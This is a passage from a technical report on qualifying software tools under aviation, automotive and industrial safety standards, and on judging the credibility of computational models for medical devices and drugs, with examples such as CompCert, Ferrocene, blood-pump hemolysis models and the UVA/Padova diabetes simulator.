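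As the last two rows show, checking the generator's output removes the need to qualify it for an aircraft or a car, but the generator stays in class T3 under IEC 61508. That standard takes the checks into account when the integrator assesses how heavily the project relies on the tool. A car project therefore cannot use the class on an industrial tool certificate to judge how much qualification work it needs, because the TCL depends on the project's own checks.

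### What carries over to the next project

Pothon writes that tool qualification in aviation applies only to a specific system whose certification plan states how the applicant will use the tool. A supplier therefore cannot qualify a tool once for all customers, although most of the evidence can be reused.

DO-330 divides the work of qualifying a commercial tool between its developer and its user. The developer writes requirements for the tool, builds it and tests it against them. The user then writes operational requirements, which refer to the developer's requirements and add the project's limits and needs. The user installs the tool on its own computers and validates it there. Pothon advises developers to package the evidence that depends on the user separately from the rest.

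A later project can reuse the qualification of an unchanged tool if it needs the same or a less rigorous TQL and keeps the version, operational requirements and environment. If only the workstation changes, the user can deal with the effects without the developer's help. A change to the tool itself requires an impact analysis and perhaps new tests. An analyser qualified as a "verification tool" under the older DO-178B may now need TQL-4, in which case EASA wants the applicant to requalify it.

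For cars and industrial plant, users commonly rely on a certificate from a body such as TÜV SÜD so they don't have to repeat the developer's part of the work. ISO 26262 still requires the integrator to confirm that the certified use matches the planned one.

### One analyser, two language subsets

In an invented example, a supplier sells an analyser that finds possible array overruns in C programs. A C program can use function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a function, to choose which function to call at run time. Under the supplier's requirements, the user must list the possible targets of each call made through a function pointer. The analyser skips any such call that has no list.

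Project One is a level B fuel gauge whose coding rules forbid function pointers. The team writes 60 small programs with planted overruns and 60 correct ones, and the analyser classifies all 120 correctly. The team claims credit only for replacing a manual check, so TQL-5 is enough.

Project Two is a cabin pressure controller at level A. It uses the same version of the analyser, the same type of workstation and the same configuration file. TQL-5 is again enough under criterion 3. However, the project's coding rules allow function pointers, and 90 of its 1,500 functions run only when called through a pointer. The configuration file doesn't list the pointer targets, so the analyser never examines these 90 functions. Its report shows no overruns and looks exactly like one for a clean program.

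In contract terms, the tool's assumptions (A) include the language features it will meet and the associated settings. Project Two's code, unlike Project One's, falls outside A. The supplier's own tests of array checking and the 120 small programs still apply for the features they cover. Project Two's team must add function pointers to its operational requirements, write new test programs with overruns hidden behind function pointers, and supply the list of the pointers' targets.

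The list also has to be complete, which depends on Project Two's code and not on the analyser, so no supplier could have checked this in advance. An easy precaution would be to compare the number of functions examined, 1,410, with the number in the program.

### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler for C that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French institute Inria. They proved, with a program that checks every step of the proof, that compilation preserves a program's meaning. If S is a source program and T the assembly code that CompCert produces from it, the theorem is roughly

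if S has no undefined behaviour, then every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S

Undefined behaviour covers operations for which the C standard defines no result, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert's guarantee does not apply to a program that performs such an operation, so the program's developers need an analyser or some other way to rule these operations out. The theorem also does not cover some of the steps from source file to machine code, including the assembling and linking that turn assembly code into an executable file.

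Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested the practical value of CompCert's correctness theorem in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the output of the compiled programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some input. In CompCert, they found wrong-code errors in the part that was unverified at the time. After Leroy's team fixed these, about six processor-years of testing found no more.

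They also found a fault that the proof could not have caught. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the space available. The mathematical description of the processor did not include that size limit, so the instruction was correct according to the theorem. The assembler rejected it, which prevented any damage.

The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the CompCert compiler for software that controls emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants, as Kästner and colleagues described in 2018. The work followed IEC 60880, the nuclear standard for software that performs the most important safety functions. MTU could use CompCert's correctness proof as evidence for the verified part of the compiler, but it needed other evidence for the rest, including checks by a tool that compares the final executable with CompCert's assembly code.

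Such a proof has limited value in aviation. Cofer says that a qualified compiler "does not buy you much" because applicants still have to test the executable on its target. A qualified compiler is more useful if an applicant proves properties of the source code and wants those proofs to count for the executable.

### Ferrocene

Ferrocene, from the German company Ferrous Systems, is a version of the standard compiler for the Rust programming language. It comes with a language specification, test evidence and a safety manual, but has no proof like CompCert's. TÜV SÜD qualified it in late 2023 for use up to ASIL D under ISO 26262 and SIL 4 under IEC 61508, and later for class C medical software under IEC 62304. The qualification covers only the listed combinations of host computer and target processor.

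These levels apply to Ferrocene as a tool. Nearly every Rust program also includes code from Rust's core library, which runs in the finished product and so needs evidence as a component. In late 2025, Ferrous Systems announced a separate certification of a subset of the core library to SIL 2. A team building a SIL 3 function could therefore use the qualified compiler, but would have to either avoid the core library's functions or produce its own evidence for the ones it calls.

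### Sound methods and their assumptions

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets mathematical analysis replace some reviews and tests. A model checker, for example, checks whether a property holds in every possible behaviour of a mathematical model. *Relation to safety standards*, published by AbsInt, which sells CompCert and several analysers, quotes the central condition that the determination of a property must be "sound". A sound method never reports that a property holds when it may not. It may raise false alarms, which take time to investigate but do not compromise safety.

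According to Cofer, soundness in this sense is a property of the method, and applicants typically support it with peer-reviewed papers. A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly, and DO-333 leaves that problem to tool qualification. Cofer thinks many researchers overestimate what tool qualification requires. For a verification tool at TQL-5, he says, the expected evidence is a set of test cases.

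A proof also depends on its assumptions, such as the range of values that a sensor can send. Moy and Ledinot write that all such assumptions should be "known, understood, and justified". In the case of Ariane 5, a sound analyser given Ariane 4's range for the horizontal bias variable would have found the unprotected conversion safe, and its proof would have been correct for that range.

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, so somebody also has to translate them into mathematics. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the draft of DO-333 that they helped to prepare. The draft asked applicants to show, by review or analysis, that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal requirement, meaning that it is at least as strict. If the landing gear must extend within 10 seconds, a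 proof that it extends within 9 is acceptable, but a proof that it extends within 11 is not.

Airbus has used proofs instead of unit tests for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function, and a proof tool tries to show that the code satisfies them. The company found this cheaper than unit testing overall, mainly because the proofs are easy to repeat when the code changes. Airbus still tests the integrated software on real hardware, analyses the compiled code and reviews the requirements by hand, because no formal method can find every missing requirement.

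### Simulators

An emulator is a program that imitates the target processor so that developers can run tests on an ordinary computer. Pothon explains that they do not need to qualify the emulator if they show the software's compatibility with the real processor some other way. If they want to use the emulated tests to show compatibility, they run a representative set of tests on both the emulator and the real processor and compare the results. The emulator can then qualify at TQL-5, but only for the kinds of test in which it has proved equivalent to the processor.

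Some developers simulate a model of the software before any code exists. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, allows such simulations to replace some reviews and analyses of the model. The FAA and EASA require the applicant to name each objective it wants to meet by simulation and justify in detail how the simulation fully satisfies it. Reviews and analyses must cover the remaining objectives.

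The restriction makes sense because a simulation covers only the cases that somebody chose to run. Five hundred simulated landings may show that a landing gear model responds correctly in those landings, but not that the model follows the project's design rules or has no unnecessary functions. According to Pothon, the use of simulation to reduce later testing was so controversial that DO-330's supporting material avoids it. The material covers only credit for verifying the model, and for that purpose it lets the applicant propose leaving the simulator unqualified. (Whether a model of the outside world matches reality is a separate matter, which neither form of simulation settles.)

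### AI code generators

DO-330 has no special category for a language model that writes code. The language model's output becomes part of the airborne software, so at level A the tool would need TQL-1 if nobody checked that output. Conventional code generators can reach TQL-1 because, as Pothon explains, their requirements include every rule for translating a design model into source code, and testers can check each rule. Nobody can list all such rules for a system that turns English instructions into code.

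Standards bodies and authorities have concentrated on AI that runs inside the product, which is the main subject of ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. No accepted method seems to have existed in 2025 or 2026 for qualifying a general AI code generator at the strictest levels. Companies that want to use one can put its code through all the usual reviews, analyses and tests, as they would a new programmer's draft. In ISO 26262's terms, they aim for TD1 and therefore TCL1.

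This works only if the checks are independent of the generator. If the same language model writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstood requirement can put the same error in both, so the tests pass. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they have far more code to review, and then the TD1 rating is no longer justified.

### The argument from a small trusted checker

Instead of trusting a complicated tool, developers can check what it produces with a simpler one. Model checkers are a good candidate because their search algorithms are elaborate and often change. Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, describe how the model checker Kind 2 can supply a certificate with each positive result. In the simplest case the certificate is a statement φ about the system's state, and a checker confirms that

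- φ holds in every starting state
- if φ holds before a step, it holds after the step
- φ implies the property that the developers want

The running example is a component that first outputs c = 1, and at each later step outputs the larger of its previous output and the sum of its inputs, a + b. The property to prove is that c is positive whenever both inputs are. The statement c > 0 can serve as a certificate because c starts at 1 and never decreases, and c > 0 implies the property.

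Anyone can confirm these three facts without knowing how Kind 2 found the statement. If Kind 2 has a bug, it may produce no certificate or a bad one, which the checker rejects. The developers lose time but don't accept a false result. A new version of Kind 2 needs no new argument, whereas a formal proof of the model checker itself would have to be redone after each change. However, somebody must generate and check a certificate for every result.

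Cofer describes the same idea for code generators. An applicant could leave the generator unqualified and qualify a checker that compares its code with the model, replacing a TQL-1 qualification with one at TQL-5. TQL-5 assumes criterion 3. If the applicant also uses the checker to skip other tests, criterion 2 may raise its qualification to TQL-4 at levels A and B. Under further conditions in DO-330's supporting material, the checker must cover every objective that applies to the generator's output and must run with the right settings. The generator must not be able to interfere with the checker, and the two must not share a mistake, for example through a common library.

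Using two unqualified tools to check each other is a weaker arrangement. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative to qualification, but Pothon reports that an industry forum could not agree on guidance. Cofer answers "probably" to the question of whether either tool would need qualification.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated whether an applicant could qualify the certificate checker under DO-330 instead of the model checker. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the accompanying qualification of Kind 2 was simulated, so it shows what the documents might look like but not that an authority would accept them for a real aircraft.

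If those conditions are met, a small checker can remove the need to qualify the tool that searches for the proof. But the checker confirms only that the property follows from the model, both of which it takes as inputs.

In the running example, a component that outputs 1 forever also satisfies the required property. If the designers wanted the component to record the largest sum so far, their property was too weak, and the checker will accept this useless component.

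Suppose they correct this and require c to be at least a + b after the first step. This property holds for the model, which uses real numbers, but the actual program might store the sum as a 16-bit signed integer. If both inputs are 20,000, the sum should be 40,000, but the program gets −25,536 and keeps its old output of 1. The certificate is still valid because it applies to the model, whose numbers have no upper limit. For much the same reason, CompCert's proof did not rule out the oversized PowerPC instruction.

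Even the translation of the designers' file into the mathematics inside the tool needs separate evidence. Mebsout and Tinelli translate the file with two independently written programs, then prove that the two translations behave alike. They acknowledge that this supports the translation but doesn't guarantee it, since both programs could mistranslate the same feature of the language. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake in the file itself.

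Dalrymple and colleagues also want proof certificates that others can audit, and they say that what a certificate shows would be relative to the world model. For the vehicle that must never hit a pedestrian, an integrator could confirm the proof in minutes by running a small checker, but it would still have to find out whether pedestrians on its own routes move as the model assumes.

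## Judging a computational model for its context of use

Medical device makers who simulate a device instead of testing it also have to check whether the model matches reality. Their main standard is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018.

Some of these models are effectively world models, though they are not called that. For example, developers can test a device that adjusts treatment automatically on a simulated patient, which is a model of how a patient's body responds to the device's actions. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* covers models of this kind.

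Under V&V 40, no model is credible in general. An engineer judges it for a context of use, which is the role and scope of the model in answering a particular question. Blood pumps show why this matters. A flow model of a pump predicts the pressure it delivers and the shear stress on the blood. Engineers use the stress to estimate hemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells. Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, give a common formula:

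D = A × τ^β × t^α

D is the damage, τ is the shear stress, and t is how long the blood is exposed to that stress. A, β and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If β is 2, a predicted stress that is 10% too low makes the predicted damage 19% too low, even if the predicted pressure is accurate.

The formula itself may also be wrong. Dirkes (2026) compared hemolysis models on a benchmark pump and nozzle. Predictions from stress-based formulas like this one differed from the measured damage by several orders of magnitude, while those from a model of how the cells stretch and leak stayed within the experimental spread. An engineer could therefore have good reason to trust a flow model's pressure predictions but none to trust its hemolysis figures.

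This view of models is older than V&V 40. A 2007 National Academies review of models in regulation cited a 1976 comparison of models to tools such as hammers, which people design for stated tasks. It also cited the argument that complex models can never be truly validated, only "invalidated".

### Verification, validation and applicability

Verification checks whether the software solves the model's equations correctly, and it needs no real-world measurements. Engineers can run the software on a problem with a known exact solution and compare the results. One team that simulated a heart with an implanted pump checked its software against two textbook flows through a tube, and all errors were below 2.4%.

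They also have to estimate the numerical error in the simulation they actually want to use. Flow software divides the inside of a pump into small cells, and smaller cells usually give a more accurate solution. Suppose an engineer halves the cell size twice, and the highest predicted stress goes from 200 to 190 to 187.5 pascals. The second change is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, all further halvings together would change the result by about

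2.5/4 + 2.5/16 + 2.5/64 + … ≈ 0.8 pascals

so the numerical error is small.

Validation means checking whether the model agrees with measurements. A finer mesh cannot correct a wrong hemolysis formula, so the engineer has to pump real blood and measure the hemolysis. Validation without verification is also risky, because a numerical error can cancel an error in the physics and make the model match the measurements by chance.

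Applicability is the relevance of those validation tests to the context of use. If engineers measured hemolysis at three pump settings and want to rely on the model at a fourth, they have to argue that agreement at the three is evidence of agreement at the fourth. This is the same question as whether a new environment lies within a component's assumptions (A), except that an engineer with a good physical model can sometimes justify going a little beyond the tested conditions.

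### From a question to a risk grade

The process starts with a question of interest, which is the specific decision or concern the model will help settle. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, gives the example of whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The question should also be about the device or the patient, not the model.

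The company then defines the context of use by describing what it will simulate, which outputs it will use and what other evidence will help answer the question. For the fatigue question, it might combine simulated stresses with physical fatigue tests.

The company then grades model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the simulation compared with the other evidence, and is high if the simulation is the only evidence. Decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer to the question. To grade it, as with the safety classes in IEC 62304, the company assumes that something has gone wrong and then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be.

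Together the two grades give the model risk. Goodin and Taskin use this grid:

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The team with the simulated heart wanted to know which pump speeds would let the aortic valve open and still deliver enough blood. A wrong answer might lead to clots or death, so the consequence was high. But animal tests and clinical trials were due to follow, so the model's influence was low and the model risk was 3, or medium. Without those tests and trials, the same software would have had a risk of 5.

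### Credibility factors and their goals

V&V 40 helps a company decide how much testing a model needs by dividing the evidence into 13 credibility factors. It does not give step-by-step instructions for the tests. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the factors. The last column below is an inference about reuse, not part of the standard.

| Group | Credibility factors | When the context of use changes |
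|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Software quality assurance; numerical code verification | Mostly carries over with the same software |
| Calculation verification | Discretization error (from dividing space and time into steps); numerical solver error; use error | Repeat for the new simulations |
| Model | Model form; model inputs | Check whether simplifications that were harmless before still are |
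| Comparator (the physical test) | Test samples; test conditions | Measurements stand, but may fall short of a higher goal |
| Assessment | Equivalency of inputs; output comparison | Repeat for any new output |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest; relevance of the validation activities | Always argue afresh |

For each factor, the company writes a scale of increasingly rigorous activities and picks a goal that suits the model risk. For test samples, the scale might run from one sample, to several, to enough for statistical analysis. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides that predates the standard, has a scale for comparing outputs. It runs from looking at two plots side by side to calculating the difference and accounting for the uncertainty in both the simulation and the experiment.

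A medium-risk model typically needs a level near the middle of each scale, although a company can justify going higher on one factor and lower on another. After doing the work, the company judges whether all the evidence together supports the context of use, a step for which V&V 40 has no formula.

Engineers outside medicine also tie the amount of evidence to the intended use. NASA has a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, and ASME's slides cite NASA's standards website on this point.

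### One blood pump in two contexts of use

Goodin and Taskin summarise an example, with hypothetical results, of judging whether a centrifugal pump's hemolysis is acceptable for its intended use. The pump is a public benchmark design from an FDA study.

In the first context of use, the pump supports a patient during bypass surgery. The flow model predicts which two combinations of flow and speed are likely to damage the most blood. Engineers then run the pump with blood at those two settings and at a third setting with low flow. If the prediction is wrong, the measurements are still correct, but a more damaging setting may go untested.

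In the second context of use, the pump supports a failing heart, at flows of 2 to 6 litres a minute and speeds of 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The model has to predict hemolysis at two additional extreme settings where nobody has tested the pump with blood. The model's influence is high because it is the only evidence at those settings. The consequence is also high, because surgeons may have to remove a pump that destroys too many blood cells in another operation. The model risk is therefore 5.

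The last row of this table adds an invented third context, in which the manufacturer changes the impeller and does no new blood tests at all:

| Context of use | What the model does | Blood tests available | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | Picks the two likely worst settings | At those two settings and one other | The model ranks settings correctly |
| Support for a failing heart | Also predicts hemolysis at two untested settings | The same three | The size of its errors, and that the three tests are relevant to the other two settings |
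| New impeller | Predicts hemolysis at every setting | Old impeller only | All of that, and that errors measured on the old shape also hold for the new one |

For the second context, the engineers quantified the numerical error in velocity and hemolysis. They measured the flow inside the pump with a blood substitute, tested hemolysis with pig or human blood, and repeated each measurement five times. They also varied the model's inputs at random within their uncertainty to see how much the predictions changed. They used the hemolysis level of a pump already on the market as the acceptable limit.

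At the first tested setting, hemolysis stayed below the limit even after allowing for uncertainty. At the other two, the uncertainty was wide enough that hemolysis might exceed the limit. For one of the untested settings, the engineers concluded that the pump was acceptable, assuming the model's error there resembled the error at the first setting. For the other, they found the model not credible enough, so the manufacturer would need more evidence, such as animal tests or a direct comparison with a marketed pump.

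The engineers had met their goal for applicability, because the tested settings covered those most likely to damage blood, but they still could not answer the question for the whole operating range. Meeting the credibility goals shows that the work was rigorous enough, though the results can still be disappointing.

The invented third context resembles a real case in orthopaedics. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* first examines whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, weakens an existing plate. It then examines whether the validated model can predict the strength of new shapes, such as precurved plates. The second answer depends far more on applicability, because the tested plates had different shapes from the new ones.

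### The FDA's guidance for medical devices

In November 2023 the FDA issued final guidance on simulations that companies submit with their devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). It is not binding. One reason for writing it was that submissions often lacked a clear rationale for trusting the model, according to the FDA's abstract. The guidance has nine steps:

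1. State the question of interest.
2. State the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Choose which kinds of evidence to collect.
5. Choose credibility factors for that evidence and set a goal for each.
6. Explain why the planned evidence would be enough if the results come out as expected.
7. Carry out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the FDA.
8. Judge whether the actual evidence supports the context of use.
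9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results.

Most of this comes from V&V 40. The main addition is in step 4. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a company will validate its model with new, well-controlled laboratory tests. That works for a question such as how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, but it does not suit a model of a living patient. The FDA therefore recognises eight categories of evidence:

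| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Code verification | The software implements the equations correctly |
| Calibration | The model fits the data that engineers used to tune it |
| Bench test validation | It agrees with independent laboratory tests |
| In vivo validation | It agrees with data from animals or patients |
| Population-based validation | A set of simulated patients matches a real population overall |
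| Emergent behaviour | It reproduces known effects that nobody built into it |
| Plausibility | Its equations and assumptions are reasonable |
| Calculation verification or uncertainty analysis for the context of use | The numerical error or uncertainty is known under the conditions of the intended use |

Some categories are weaker than others for a given purpose, although they are not ranked overall. Good calibration, for example, shows only that the model can match the data used to calibrate it. The FDA recommends that every submission cover code verification, numerical error, and some evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour.

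At the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, someone asked whether a company could get a high-risk device approved on simulation alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team, answered "in theory, absolutely", but expected it to be very hard because influence and consequence would both be near their maximum. He thought a mixture of clinical and simulated data was more realistic.

The guidance covers models that start from physical laws or known mechanisms, and excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data. The exclusion makes sense because much of V&V 40 assumes that an engineer can write down the governing equations and check the software against them. Known physics also gives some reason to trust a model slightly outside the tested range, which a model based only on data lacks.

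Many newer models combine physics-based simulation with machine learning. For instance, a company might simulate blood flow with physics and then train a fast machine-learning model to imitate the results. For now, the FDA recommends separating the parts as far as possible and using the guidance only for the physics-based ones. This leaves a gap in the assessment where the parts connect. Each part could pass its own assessment even if the physics-based part sends the learned part inputs that were absent from its training data.

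### Models in drug regulation

Drug companies use models to choose doses or to predict how a medicine will behave in children. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, adopted common principles for such models in January 2026. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect in the European Union on 23 July. The FDA announced its final version in June, in *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). Like other FDA guidance, that version is not binding.

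M15 credits V&V 40 for some of its concepts and keeps the question of interest, context of use, model influence and model risk. But it handles mixed grades differently, and when influence and consequence differ, whichever matters more may determine the model risk. The simulated heart, with low influence and high consequence, might count as high risk under M15, although it was medium on Goodin and Taskin's grid.

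M15 adds "model impact", which measures how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A model that replaces a standard trial could have a high impact even if a mistake would do little harm. The company and the regulator use this grade to decide how early they should talk.

Unlike the FDA's device guidance, M15 covers machine learning. It also suits reuse, because the company describes a model and its evaluation in an analysis report and fills in a separate assessment table for each question of interest. If a new question comes up later, the company can refer to the existing report but must write a new table with a new context of use and new risk grades.

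The FDA published a draft of *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* in January 2025. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, such as predictions that reduce the number of animal studies. It leaves out drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission. The draft has seven steps, and the first three (question, context of use and risk) come from V&V 40, although ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models.

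After those three steps, the evidence is quite different because a learned model has no governing equations to check. Instead, the company describes its training data and how it trained and evaluated the model. The data must be reliable and represent the relevant patients or manufacturing process. The draft also discusses maintaining the model's credibility over the life of a product, which matters if the incoming data change.

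The FDA still called this document a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* at the end of June 2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the two agencies issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, which recommend a risk-based approach over a product's whole life.

### How much rests on judgement

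Every grade in these schemes depends on somebody's opinion. Brent Craven of the FDA said at the agency's webinar that justifying the amount of evidence is "somewhat subjective sometimes". *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* makes a similar complaint, and adds that the problem remains even when engineers have rigorously quantified every uncertainty. A single grade can also affect others. If the team with the simulated heart had called its model's influence medium instead of low, the risk would have risen from 3 to 4, and most of its goals might have risen too.

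The usual reply is that companies have to write down their reasons and can discuss them with the FDA before paying for tests. This probably catches the worst misjudgements, but two reviewers can read the same reasons and still disagree.

The required accuracy can be set more precisely if the device has a clear safety limit. *A "Threshold based" Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025), an FDA research tool, ties the acceptable error to the distance from that limit. In an invented example, blood cells are safe below 300 pascals. If the simulation gives 100 and the measurement 130, the difference of 30 hardly matters because both are far below the limit. If the values are 250 and 280, the same difference is larger than the 20 pascals between the measurement and the limit, so the model is not accurate enough. The approach replaces an opinion about "good agreement"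 with a calculation, but many questions have no such limit.

Malinauskas and colleagues (2017) describe an FDA project in which more than 20 independent groups simulated the same benchmark devices. Their predicted velocities differed from the measurements most often where the flow separates from a surface, for example just past the narrow part of the nozzle. The project did not test whether assessors are consistent, which would mean giving several of them the same credibility report and comparing their risk grades and final decisions.

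### Relevance without a scale

Applicability is harder to grade than the other factors because engineers have no agreed way to measure how far a test is from the intended use. The FDA shares its benchmark measurements of hemolysis so companies can check their software, but its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* states that these measurements cover only the benchmark shapes, and that a company may need further tests for its own device. Two pumps with the same listed operating conditions, such as speed and flow, can still differ in the narrow gaps where the stress is highest.

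Engineers can reduce the problem by choosing tests that surround the intended use, so that the model interpolates between measurements instead of extrapolating beyond them. They can also look at how the error changes from test to test. In the study of the simulated heart, agreement was better in the middle of the range and worst at high pump speed. That pattern is a good reason to distrust the model at even higher speeds, and an average of the errors would not have shown it.

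### Contexts that are too narrow

A company that cannot validate its model for an ambitious use may choose a narrower use instead. According to ASME's slides, the company might need to redefine the context of use if the plan is not achievable. This is often the honest thing to do, though critics could see it as changing the criteria to suit the model. For example, the blood pump's manufacturer could stop relying on the model at the setting where it was not credible, and test the pump with blood there instead.

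Under M15, the question of interest can be broader than the model's intended use, so reviewers can notice a gap that nobody has filled. If the question is whether a pump's hemolysis is acceptable from 2 to 6 litres a minute and the model covers only 3 to 5, other evidence has to cover the rest. The company could hide the gap by narrowing the question to 3 to 5 litres a minute as well. The credibility report would then look complete, and a reviewer would have to compare it with the pump's instructions for use to see that patients will run the pump at 2 and at 6.

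A company can also make the model's influence look low by promising other evidence. The simulated heart had only medium risk because animal tests and clinical trials were to follow. If a later team reuses that model after the trials are cancelled or cut back, the model has more influence than the report states, and someone has to grade the risk again.

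## Models qualified once for many applicants

Under V&V 40, each company has to argue for its own model, even if a competitor has just made nearly the same argument about the same software. But if many companies could use a model, some regulators will examine it once, for a stated context of use, and let later applicants cite the result. This resembles the FAA's acceptance letter for software, except that no product containing the model has to gain approval first.

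### The FDA's development tools

Under its Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) programme, the FDA qualifies tools for assessing devices. A tool can be a method, a material or a measurement. Under FDA guidance, each qualification applies to a specified context of use. Computational models belong to a category called non-clinical assessment models, which also includes animal models.

Anyone can apply, including a university, and the FDA charges no fee. The applicant first sends a proposal with the tool's context of use and performance criteria. According to the consultancy RegDesk, the applicant then submits a package comparing the tool's performance with those criteria. The FDA also considers how much the tool would benefit public health and whether the advantages of relying on it outweigh the disadvantages.

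According to FDA slides, each qualified tool has a public summary of its context of use, the evidence, and its advantages and limitations. The summary omits proprietary information, so a later user may know what a model is good for without seeing the data behind it.

FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* (2023) says that device makers do not have to "reconfirm the suitability" of a qualified tool. They still have to use it only within its context of use and show that their own device is safe. The FDA also shares many tools that it has not qualified, and its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* warns that the agency has not evaluated their suitability for any specific context of use.

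Chen (2026), in *FDA Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, counts 21 qualified tools. Computational models are probably a small minority, since they share one of four categories with animal and laboratory models.

### The European scheme

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls its scheme "qualification of novel methodologies". A developer can ask for advice on the evidence it would need, and later for an opinion that drug companies can cite. The agency publishes a draft for comment before its medicines committee adopts the opinion.

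By October 2025 the EMA had qualified one modelling platform, the drug simulator Simcyp, according to its workshop report (EMA, 2026). The developers of an immune system simulator went through the advice procedure from 2021 to 2024 but received only a letter of support.

Qualification is voluntary, because a company can instead have a model assessed as part of its own drug application. Some workshop participants doubted that developers gain enough from qualification. Others pointed out that the procedure assumes a model will be used for many drugs, while many disease models are used for only one.

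### A simulator in place of animal trials

The best-documented shared model comes from diabetes research. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, and a control program calculates how much insulin a pump should deliver.

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator, now called the UVA/Padova simulator, to test such controllers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its equations, which follow glucose from the stomach into the blood and tissues, and insulin from the skin into the blood. The equations have 26 adjustable parameters, and each virtual patient is one set of values. The original version had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and imitated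 the errors of three commercial sensors and the delays of two pumps.

The simulator lets developers run tests that would be too dangerous to run on a person. In one test, a faulty pump emptied its 300-unit insulin reservoir at full speed. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in an insensitive one. Developers can use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

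In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. The developers deposited its description with the agency in a master file, years before the MDDT programme existed. In April the FDA allowed a human trial of a new controller based solely on simulations. UVA Health said this cut development time from several years to six months.

Kovatchev and colleagues expected other researchers to use the same route, but thought it "premature" to call the simulator FDA-approved. They stressed that good performance in simulation did not guarantee good performance in patients, and that simulation could not replace clinical trials. Because a supervised trial still had to follow simulation, an error in the model could do only limited harm.

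### How well the virtual patients matched real ones

The developers compared the simulator with the clinically observed range of insulin correction factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose), glucose records from children in a trial, and records from adults whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered. They also compared simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors in 28 patients and found no significant difference.

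The virtual patients had a weaker basis. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that in 2008 reliable parameter distributions existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers kept the variation between those adults and changed some of the averages to represent the disease. They then changed some averages again to represent children and adolescents. *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) notes that nobody had yet fitted the model to data from people with type 1 diabetes.

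Some of the simulator's predictions matched results in people. One type of controller gave virtual patients too much insulin after meals and caused hypoglycaemia a few hours later, as researchers had already seen in a human study. But the simulator underestimated how often hypoglycaemia, the main danger of giving insulin automatically, would occur. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that in later trials of closed-loop control, in which the program sets the dose, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones.

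The developers corrected this in a 2013 version, which the FDA also accepted. In that version, insulin acts more strongly when glucose is low, and the model includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Its virtual patients start from an average of about 120 mg/dl instead of 140. According to the title of their paper, Visentin and colleagues found that the simulator matched glucose records from a clinical trial.

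| Version | Main changes | Scenarios it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Original 300 virtual patients | A single meal |
| 2013 | Stronger insulin action at low glucose; glucagon; a filter for implausible patients | A single meal |
| 2018 | Insulin sensitivity that varies over the day; new models of sensor error | A single day |

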